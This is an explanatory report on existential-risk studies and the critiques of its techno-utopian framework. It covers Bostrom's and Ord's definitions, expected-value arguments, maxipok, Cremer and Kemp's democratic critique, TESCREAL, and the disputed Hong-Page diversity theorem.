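# Critiques of existential-risk studies and its techno-utopian approach

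## What existential-risk studies is and what its critics object to

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover. Its researchers come from philosophy, computer science, biology, climate science and public policy. They ask which disasters could be that bad, how each might come about, how likely it is, why it would matter morally and how to prevent it. Some of the dangers are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Others, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), come from human activity.

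The field focuses mostly on human-made dangers, largely because humanity has a long record of surviving natural ones. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a literature review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites an estimate based on that record that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any given year. There is no comparable record for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so estimates of those risks rest on expert judgment. The best known come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI alone at one in ten. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in these estimates.

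Many of the field's critics agree that somebody should study these dangers. They object to its founding ideas, which they think determine in advance which dangers look important, whose lives count and what governments should do.

### How the field formed

Scientists worried about human extinction long before it became a field of study. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and colleagues modeled a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and crops fail worldwide. In the opening chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard and Émile Torres tell this history and date the unified field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier writers had mostly considered one threat at a time, but Bostrom put them all into a single category.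 His list included nuclear war, comet strikes, self-replicating nanotechnology, a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human mind) and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody might switch off.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Around the same time, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was building up what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organization devoted to AI safety, or keeping advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. Both men hoped that technology would help people overcome their biological limits, and the technologies they hoped for were often the ones they feared most.

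Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, became a second source of people and money at the end of the 2000s. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, followed by the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Centre for Human Compatible AI in 2016. Ord, who had co-founded one of the movement's first organizations, brought the subject to a wide readership with his 2020 book *The Precipice*. By 2023 concern about AI had spread well beyond the field, and many leading technologists signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

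Beard and Torres also say that since the late 2010s researchers have joined the field from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and that many of them have no interest in the founders' philosophy or dislike it.

### The ideas behind the founding framework

Transhumanism is the view that it is good to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Ozy Brennan, who defends the community around the field against some of its critics, gives examples in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*: living indefinitely, gaining a new sense such as echolocation, or giving mathematical ability like John von Neumann's to anyone who wants it.

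Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, regardless of who has it or when they live. If everybody is equally happy in two worlds, one with a million people and one with two million, a total utilitarian considers the larger world twice as good, whether the extra million live now or in the year 5000.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A longtermist donor might fund work on a treaty that lowers the chance of nuclear war for centuries to come rather than a hospital that would help patients this year. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the overriding consideration in the most important decisions.

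Effective altruism uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its early members compared charities by results and gave, for instance, to malaria prevention in poor countries, because they believed the life of a stranger 10,000 miles away matters as much as a neighbor's. Some then applied the same reasoning to people in the distant future, which led them to focus on existential risk.

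Much of that reasoning relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A rescue plan that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 trapped miners, and otherwise saves no one, has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a plan that is certain to save 50.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, genocide is local but "terminal" for a people, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a Nazi-style empire that lasted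 ten years would be an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom called the prospect horrible.

Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept extinction in the definition and rewrote the rest as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He tied that potential to technological maturity, his term for capabilities near the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity can fail in four ways on this account:

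- It dies out before reaching maturity.
- It survives but never gets there, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off.
- It reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- It reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

A peaceful civilization that permanently stopped developing far short of maturity would count as an existential catastrophe, even if leveling off caused no deaths.

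Ord's definition is shorter and leaves out technological maturity. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and names three forms this destruction could take: extinction, a collapse of civilization without recovery, and a dystopia without escape.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, offer another definition, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". This is meant to handle a case that Bostrom's wording handles badly, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and people have only a slight chance of ever getting free. If they do get free, the loss was not permanent, so it is unclear whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording. Suppose, for illustration,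 that a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is one in ten. The takeover then reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 10, which makes it an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend talking about extinction wherever that simpler term will serve. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why philosophers in the field want a broader concept. Humanity will die out eventually in any case, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early. If our descendants evolved into another species, that alone need not be a loss. And some outcomes might be about as bad as extinction even though people survive, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population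 at subsistence level for the rest of its history.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It also covers worldwide disasters from which humanity might recover, and researchers set different minimum thresholds for it. One common threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which today means about 800 million people. Another, from a book that Bostrom co-edited, is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. Covid-19, which Ord estimates killed more than 25 million people, passes the second threshold but falls far short of the first. "Covid was not an existential risk," Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), though he thought it had exposed how poorly institutions would cope with one.

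### The parties to the dispute

Bostrom, Ord, Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill are prominent defenders of the original framework or of arguments close to it. They think an existential catastrophe would be so bad mainly because the whole future would be lost, so even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. Bostrom reaches this conclusion by an expected-value calculation and draws from it a rule he calls maxipok, under which people acting for the sake of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. Ord also gives reasons that non-utilitarians could accept, including obligations between generations.

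This report names the democratic critics after *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding framework the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They present it as an ideal type, to which particular authors conform more or less closely. They argue that few people hold all three views, and that it is dangerous to let a small, well-connected group decide on that basis which risks everyone else should run. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from which futures are best, and they want the public to have a say in the resulting policies.

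Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a more sweeping charge. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six movements they consider related to it: extropianism (an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the hope for a sudden leap in machine intelligence), cosmism (which looks to a human future in space), rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do nearly any mental task, and that they descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that talk of "safety" helps AI companies escape responsibility for harm they already cause. Brennan doubts that the label explains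 much.

Indigenous, decolonial, feminist and ecological critics begin from catastrophes that have already happened. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. For the peoples who disappeared, that was the end of the world. Speaking of "humanity" as a single agent facing a future danger can hide who caused such harms and who suffered them. Derek Woods and Joshua Schuster make a related objection in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). According to *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay from CAPAS, a research center in Heidelberg, they accuse Bostrom of a bias towards spectacular disasters and technological rescue, and of caring too little about people whose ways of life are under threat now.

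The pluralists want to keep the field and widen it. Beard and Hobson collect work by researchers who share no single account of existential risk and who borrow methods from disaster studies. Their usual example is an earthquake, in which the shaking (the hazard) seldom kills anyone directly. People die because buildings collapse easily (vulnerability) and because they live in those buildings where earthquakes happen (exposure). Studying all three reveals more ways to prevent deaths than studying the hazard alone, and the pluralists expect the same to be true of global disasters.

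Several of the critics have worked inside the field. When they wrote their paper, Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge center, and the pluralists' anthology reprints it. Torres wrote the field's history with Beard and, before that, introduced the term "agential risk" for the danger from people who would destroy the world, on purpose or by accident, if they had the means. So the parties often know one another's arguments well, and they disagree on fairly specific questions:

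1. Can anyone define existential risk without first choosing a vision of the ideal future?
2. How much worse is extinction than a catastrophe that kills billions and leaves survivors?
3. Should researchers study hazards one by one, or the fragile systems that turn a shock into a disaster?
4. Does concern for extinction come at the expense of people alive today?
5. Who pays for the research and who does it, and does that affect what they find?
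6. Could warnings of existential threats help governments to justify emergency powers?
7. Is it safer to build protective technology quickly or to hold dangerous technology back?

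## The case for putting existential risk first

The usual argument for putting existential risk first starts from the idea that people matter equally no matter when they live. Balwit explains the argument in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, for readers who know longtermism mainly from its critics. There could be a huge number of future people, because a typical species lasts long enough to give humanity hundreds of thousands more years, and Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, so even a small cut in its probability would do a great deal of good, if somebody can achieve it.

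The most disputed claim is that it is a loss when people never come to exist. One can believe that we owe a lot to whoever lives in the future and still think that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile. People who wanted children would suffer, but Balwit thinks the outcome would also be bad because eventually nobody would be left to laugh at a joke or look at a painting. When longtermists mourn humanity's lost "potential", they mainly mean these missing people.

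### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives might be lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. An advanced civilization might get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also made an estimate without simulated minds, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

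Bostrom concluded from these figures that safety matters far more than speed, although they seem to favor the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could hardly delay space settlement by more than a few decades, whereas extinction would prevent it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of that length. Bostrom wrote that "for standard utilitarians", reducing existential risk should therefore be priority number one, two, three and four.

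Balwit objects that Torres quoted this line without its opening words and so presented a conclusion about utilitarianism as Bostrom's own view. The argument does apply to more than utilitarians, though. Bostrom says it holds for anyone who gives full weight to each additional good life, however many others there are, and who does not discount lives for being far away in time. Such a person may well think that friendship, character or beauty matters as much to a good life as pleasure does.

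In his 2013 paper Bostrom applied the same reasoning to very small changes in risk. He took 10⁵² lives as a lower bound on what a technologically mature civilization could produce, again counting minds that run on computers, and gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct. He then asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The calculation has three steps:

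- A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
- One billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
- Multiplying 10⁵⁰ by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ expected lives.

Bostrom instead puts the value at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰. On his own assumptions, the result should be ten billion times larger. A reader raised the problem in a forum post, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*.

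Correcting the error strengthens Bostrom's argument on its own terms but doesn't change his recommendations. This is somewhat worrying, because if an error of ten orders of magnitude doesn't change the conclusion, evidence about how well a project works will seldom change it either. On this reasoning, almost any reduction in extinction risk, however small, outweighs saving everyone now alive. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing risk, and others call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of vast benefits determine what we do.

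Much smaller numbers would still support a weaker version of the argument. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity never leaves Earth and there are no simulated minds. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Bostrom's larger numbers depend on technology. The energy of nearly all stars currently goes to waste, and only a very advanced civilization could use it to support lives. Technology could also help humanity survive longer. If people settled other planets, humanity could outlast the Earth, and a single disaster would be less likely to wipe everyone out. Bostrom expects that a civilization able to settle the supercluster could also make its members' lives worth living. He hopes for more than that, and has written that permanently ruling out transforming human biology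 might itself be an existential catastrophe. Although he thinks new technology causes most of the danger, he also thinks that giving it up permanently would lose most of what there is to protect.

When deciding where money should go, longtermists usually consider how many people already work on a problem and whether more work would help, as well as how much is at stake. Balwit stresses that they are asking where the next dollar does the most good, not how society should divide all its resources. When Balwit wrote, longtermist causes received about $200 million a year, while the world spent around $60 billion on ice cream. One can therefore put existential risk first for additional effort and still want governments to spend far more on climate change.

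### Maxipok and a longtermist objection to it

Maxipok, short for maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", is convenient because one only has to judge which action makes catastrophe least likely, rather than rank all the possible futures. But it treats all OK outcomes alike, which is a fair approximation only if they are about equally good.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, rejects maxipok for this reason, even on the assumption that strong longtermism is true. It splits the value that an action adds into two parts:

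(P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and V is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. The first part of the sum comes from making catastrophe less likely, and it is the only part that counts under Maxipok. The second part comes from making the future better or worse if humanity avoids catastrophe.

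In the paper's example, terrorists with bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would entrench authoritarian control and permanently make the future 5% worse. If the future is otherwise worth 100 units, removing the risk adds 1 unit of expected value and the authoritarian control subtracts 5. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

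Bostrom could reply that extinction is all or nothing and that, as he has suggested, many civilizations that are good enough would keep improving until they came close to the best possible track. In that case, almost every future would be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and only the chance of catastrophe would matter much. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters with the example of an immortal dictator who learns what is morally best but does not care. Rival groups might also divide up the universe's resources and use them in very different ways. These cases make maxipok unsafe as a general rule. A longtermist who accepts them would still work to prevent extinction, but would also try to influence who holds power and whose values prevail when lasting decisions are made, such as those about the legal rights of digital minds.

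### Grounds that do not depend on the size of the future

In a 2019 talk about *The Precipice*, Ord said that the argument from the future inspires him most, but he also gave four others. An existential catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive when it struck. It would also betray the past, because the last generation would fail to pass on the knowledge and institutions that some 10,000 generations had built up, and every temple and poem would be lost. Running such a risk shows that humanity lacks patience, prudence and wisdom, which Ord treats as virtues that a civilization can have. Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, and so the only chance for the universe to understand itself.

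These grounds lead to different conclusions. Concern for people alive now supports preventing any disaster that could kill billions, and on this view extinction is worse than near-extinction only in proportion to the deaths. The appeal to the past singles out extinction and permanent collapse, since either would end the inheritance, but it gives no reason to want a larger population or to settle other galaxies. Civilizational virtue bears mainly on dangers that people create themselves, and it offers a reason to avoid recklessness but no way to decide how much caution is enough. Cosmic significance depends on whether humans are the only intelligent life in the universe, which nobody knows, and it supports preserving intelligent life more than multiplying it.

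Cremer and Kemp object that such considerations explain why people of many moral views should worry about extinction, but not why the far future should outweigh everything else. That seems right. Defenders of the field can fairly cite Ord's list as evidence that concern about extinction is widely shared, but not that many moral traditions endorse Bostrom's arithmetic.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* addresses spending, which Ord's list does not cover. It uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century from Ord, with 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined chance of a catastrophe is 17%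 over the century, or about 1.85% in a decade. An average American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then consider a package that includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life saved, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting future generations or foreigners.

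The argument is weakest in assuming that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a figure Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar. With their other cautious assumptions, the package would cost more than it is worth if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, and with less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because they would be worth their cost even if they only made pandemics like Covid-19 somewhat rarer.

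Shulman and Thornley think the astronomical argument justifies more than voters in a democracy would accept. A government that took it literally would cut pensions and medical care to fund minute reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this, and they expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it justifies the most effective measures and returns diminish steeply after that. The two approaches do set some different priorities. Preventing nuclear war ranks higher when only present people count, since Ord thinks a full-scale war is about fifty times as likely as a nuclear existential catastrophe. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization rank much lower. Shulman and Thornley would fund those only as far as citizens want to pay for them out of concern for the future, and they note that $5 per American per year would raise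 $1.65 billion.

Counting only people alive today does not always favor caution, however. Bostrom noted in 2003 that these people have an interest in speed, because without new medical technology they will die of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. In a forum post introducing the paper, Bostrom stresses that it leaves out other important factors, including the impersonal aim of minimizing existential risk. Shulman and Thornley's case avoids this difficulty largely because their package costs money but does not require postponing a life-saving technology.

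The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Cambridge center, makes an argument that does not depend on an estimate of the value of the future. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) starts from a rule of ordinary risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks. NASA officials broke it in 1986, when they launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings that cold could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Seven people died. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could destroy humanity. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside carry a much heavier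 burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

Price grants that, in general, his rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a sufficiently terrible disaster, but he replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. His rule strongly supports investigating a danger, which is inexpensive, but gives weaker support to an expensive remedy, because a false alarm can do harm too. Price himself mentions the criminal courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. His rule also does not justify neglecting present harms, and he wants the same research community to work on the short-term and long-term risks of AI.

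### Existential security and the Long Reflection

If existential risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting four centuries. Ord's first goal is therefore "existential security", a condition in which the risk is low and stays low. To reach it, humanity would need to survive the immediate dangers and build institutions that can handle dangers nobody has foreseen.

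Ord calculates that at a steady existential risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, adds that a steady risk would also be enough if it were very low. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

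Once humanity was secure, it would begin what Ord calls the Long Reflection, taking as long as it needed to work out which future it wants. Moral philosophers would be central to this, but he thinks they would need help from scientists, engineers, economists and political theorists to find out which futures are possible and how to reach them. Humanity would start fulfilling its potential only after this period. Ord sees no harm in starting to reflect now, but he considers safety more urgent.

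The Long Reflection lets Ord argue for protecting humanity's future without first saying what that future should be. People who want a quiet life on Earth and people who want to settle the galaxy could both support it, because each group would keep the chance to persuade the other. Critics suspect this reasoning is circular, because deciding which options to keep open already requires some view of which are worth having. Balwit likes the idea but accepts that it is an idealization and may never happen.

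## The democratic critique: whose values and whose decision

Under Ord's plan, humanity as a whole would choose its future during the Long Reflection, but only once it was safe. Until then, somebody has to decide which dangers matter most and what people should give up to avoid them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group of researchers and donors has too much say in those decisions, which rest on moral views few people hold. They don't dispute that human extinction deserves study. Some reviewers of early drafts asked whether they hated longtermism, and Cremer and Kemp replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that they were both longtermists, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind.

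### An ideal type and its influence

An ideal type is a simplified description of something that takes many forms in practice. People can speak of capitalism in general, for instance, although no two countries practice it in quite the same way. Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach like this, as a combination of three claims:

- A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of well-being, largely because posthuman lives would be better than ours.
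- Failing to bring about that future would be an existential catastrophe.
- We have an overwhelming duty to prevent this failure, if necessary by exceptional means.

The three philosophies behind these claims reinforce one another. Transhumanists envision better lives and, with simulated minds, far more of them. Total utilitarians add up the well-being in all those lives, and strong longtermists let the total outweigh the interests of people alive today.

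A critic of an ideal type can refute the combination of ideas without refuting any particular author. Cremer and Kemp say that each of their objections applies to a work only to the extent that it relies on the idea in question. Ord leaves technological maturity out of his definition, so some of the objections to Bostrom don't apply to him.

Cremer and Kemp compare citations to show that the approach dominates the field. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and it is, because the newer paper was only three years old and some who cite Bostrom disagree with him. Their other evidence is better. The field's best-known popular books share Bostrom's picture of the long-term future, and so does Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the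 field's largest funders. The alternative frameworks that existed in 2021 classified risks differently but did not offer another definition of existential risk.

### How rare the views are

In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a subset of utilitarians, who are themselves a subset of consequentialists. For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, with a median age in the early thirties. The survey covers only members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would agree with the association. Still, people who hold all three views can't outnumber those who hold the rarest one.

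Cremer and Kemp stress that a rare view may be correct, but they argue that relying on it alone is risky. Every moral theory has some implications that almost everybody finds wrong, and nobody knows which theory is right, so a group that relies on one theory to act for all of humanity could make a terrible mistake. They think it would be safer for a much wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

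Some philosophers deal with moral uncertainty by weighting each moral theory by how confident they are in it. Cremer and Kemp object that total utilitarianism then tends to determine the result whenever the future population is large. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only people alive today matter and gives total utilitarianism a 1% chance of being right. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that 1% counts as 10¹⁴ lives, over ten thousand times the present population. The decision would then follow a theory this person almost entirely rejects. The calculation also assumes that one can measure value on the same scale under both theories, which is disputed.

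One could reply that philosophers should be free to explore unpopular ideas, since politicians make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the field seeks political influence and has some. As prime minister, Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work, a report by the UN secretary-general used the field's ideas, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, brings its researchers' advice to the British government.

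Many more people worry about extinction than hold the field's founding philosophy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares surveys that used the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Among 89 people who attended a public event at Harvard, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards, but they are not a typical group. Many Americans also worry about future generations. In a 2021 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 69.2% thought AI might harm future generations, while 50.7% thought it might harm them personally.

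These polls fit Cremer and Kemp's view that concern about extinction is widespread, but they do not measure how many people accept longtermism. The pollsters did not ask whether a future life counts as much as a present one, or whether permanent technological stagnation would be a catastrophe. Older studies that Cremer and Kemp cite came closer to these questions and found that people's answers depended heavily on context and wording.

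A commenter on the forum argued that the field's priorities don't depend on the rare views. If eight billion ordinary humans go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, with lifespans of about 80 years, there will be 10¹³ future lives. Even if each counts for only 1% as much as a present life, together they count for as much as 10¹¹ present lives and outweigh the present population by about twelve to one.

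This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only total utilitarians should put extinction first. But the more moderate view justifies much smaller sacrifices. On these numbers, cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 1,000 lives, whereas it is worth 100 million if there are 10¹⁶ future lives and each counts in full. The moderate view also gives no reason to put a peaceful, sustainable society that stops developing new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, as Bostrom's definition does. So the fact that few people hold the founding views matters less for whether to prevent extinction than for how much to sacrifice to prevent it and what else to treat as equally urgent.

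### Shared fate and protection against extreme measures

Cremer and Kemp take their definition of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. Under this definition, many people who think in different ways have equal power, deliberate together and then combine their preferences, for example by a majority vote. Institutions, including research institutes, can be more or less democratic in this sense.

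The critics give three reasons for wanting more democracy. One is that everybody shares the risk, so researchers who claim to protect humanity's future need a strong argument for leaving most of humanity out of the discussion. This seems right for policy, because people who will bear a risk have a claim to be consulted whether or not they would choose better than the experts. It has less force for factual questions, since a vote can't settle how long soot would stay in the atmosphere after a nuclear war.

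Another reason is that democracies can block extreme measures, such as the mass surveillance Bostrom has discussed. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilization, a trade that an expected-value calculation could recommend. They cite research showing that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and are less likely to go to war, and that women's suffrage made violent conflict even less likely.

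However, famines and wars are familiar disasters. A government that allows one may lose the next election, but it might face no consequences for neglecting an unprecedented danger until it is too late. Cremer and Kemp also cite complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops as a sign that people do not ignore large risks. But if a country rejects nuclear power and burns more coal instead, caution about one risk makes another worse.

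### Are diverse groups more accurate?

Cremer and Kemp's remaining reason is that diverse groups make better judgments. They rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), and which Page later summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem is about a problem with a finite set of possible answers, X. A function V gives each answer x a value, and exactly one answer has the highest value. A "solver" is a rule φ that starts from any answer and returns one that is at least as good, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x). Applying the same rule twice has no further effect, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). The other assumptions are:

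- All solvers use the same V, and no two answers have the same value.
- Each solver fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point.
- At every answer except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver has the highest average result.
- Team members take turns, each continuing from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the answer.
- There are unlimited identical copies of every solver.

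Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁ for which a team of N₁ randomly chosen solvers does better than a team of the N₁ individually best solvers from a random pool of N.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four answers and three solvers. The last three columns show where each solver ends up.

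| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If every starting point is equally likely, Solver 1 averages 0.75 and the others about 0.69. A team of ten Solver 1s also averages 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. All three solvers together always reach d. From a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 to c, and Solver 1 to d. Solvers 2 and 3 together average about 0.81, which is better than Solver 1, the best individual. But Solvers 1 and 3 together average only 0.75, although they differ from each other, because only Solver 2 can improve on b. As Romaniega argues, the theorem depends on somebody having an ability that the others lack, rather than on diversity as such.

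The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Hong and Page had left out the condition that no two answers have the same value, and Thompson found a counterexample without it. With that corrected, Thompson explains the proof using a die whose faces stand for six solvers, with Solver 1 the best. A random team picked by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, and a team with all six always finds the best answer. In 10,000 throws, Solver 1 will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of Solver 1, which do no better than one. The random team wins because it contains every solver, including the best. An employer who picks fifty people from a pile of applications gets fifty different people.

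Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 values. Ten random solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but found that teams chosen to be as different as possible did worse than the typical random team. Thompson's explanation is that randomness often improves algorithms, with or without diversity. The comparison between these teams is not decisive, because the random team Thompson describes already scored 131 out of a possible 135 for diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes more cautiously that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show whether or when it does.

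In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) applies the theorem to politics. The more people take part in a decision, the more ways of thinking they are likely to bring to it, so inclusive deliberation should lead to better decisions than rule by a few. Landemore's example is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that turns a nearly unanimous guilty verdict into an acquittal.

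A verdict has only two options, though, and *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) points out that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold when that is so. The theorem requires each solver to get stuck somewhere short of the best answer. If there is only one wrong answer, they all get stuck there, and nobody can find the improvement that the theorem also requires. Treating the jurors as searching among many possible accounts of the crime could avoid this problem, but real jurors can also talk one another out of the right answer, which the theorem rules out.

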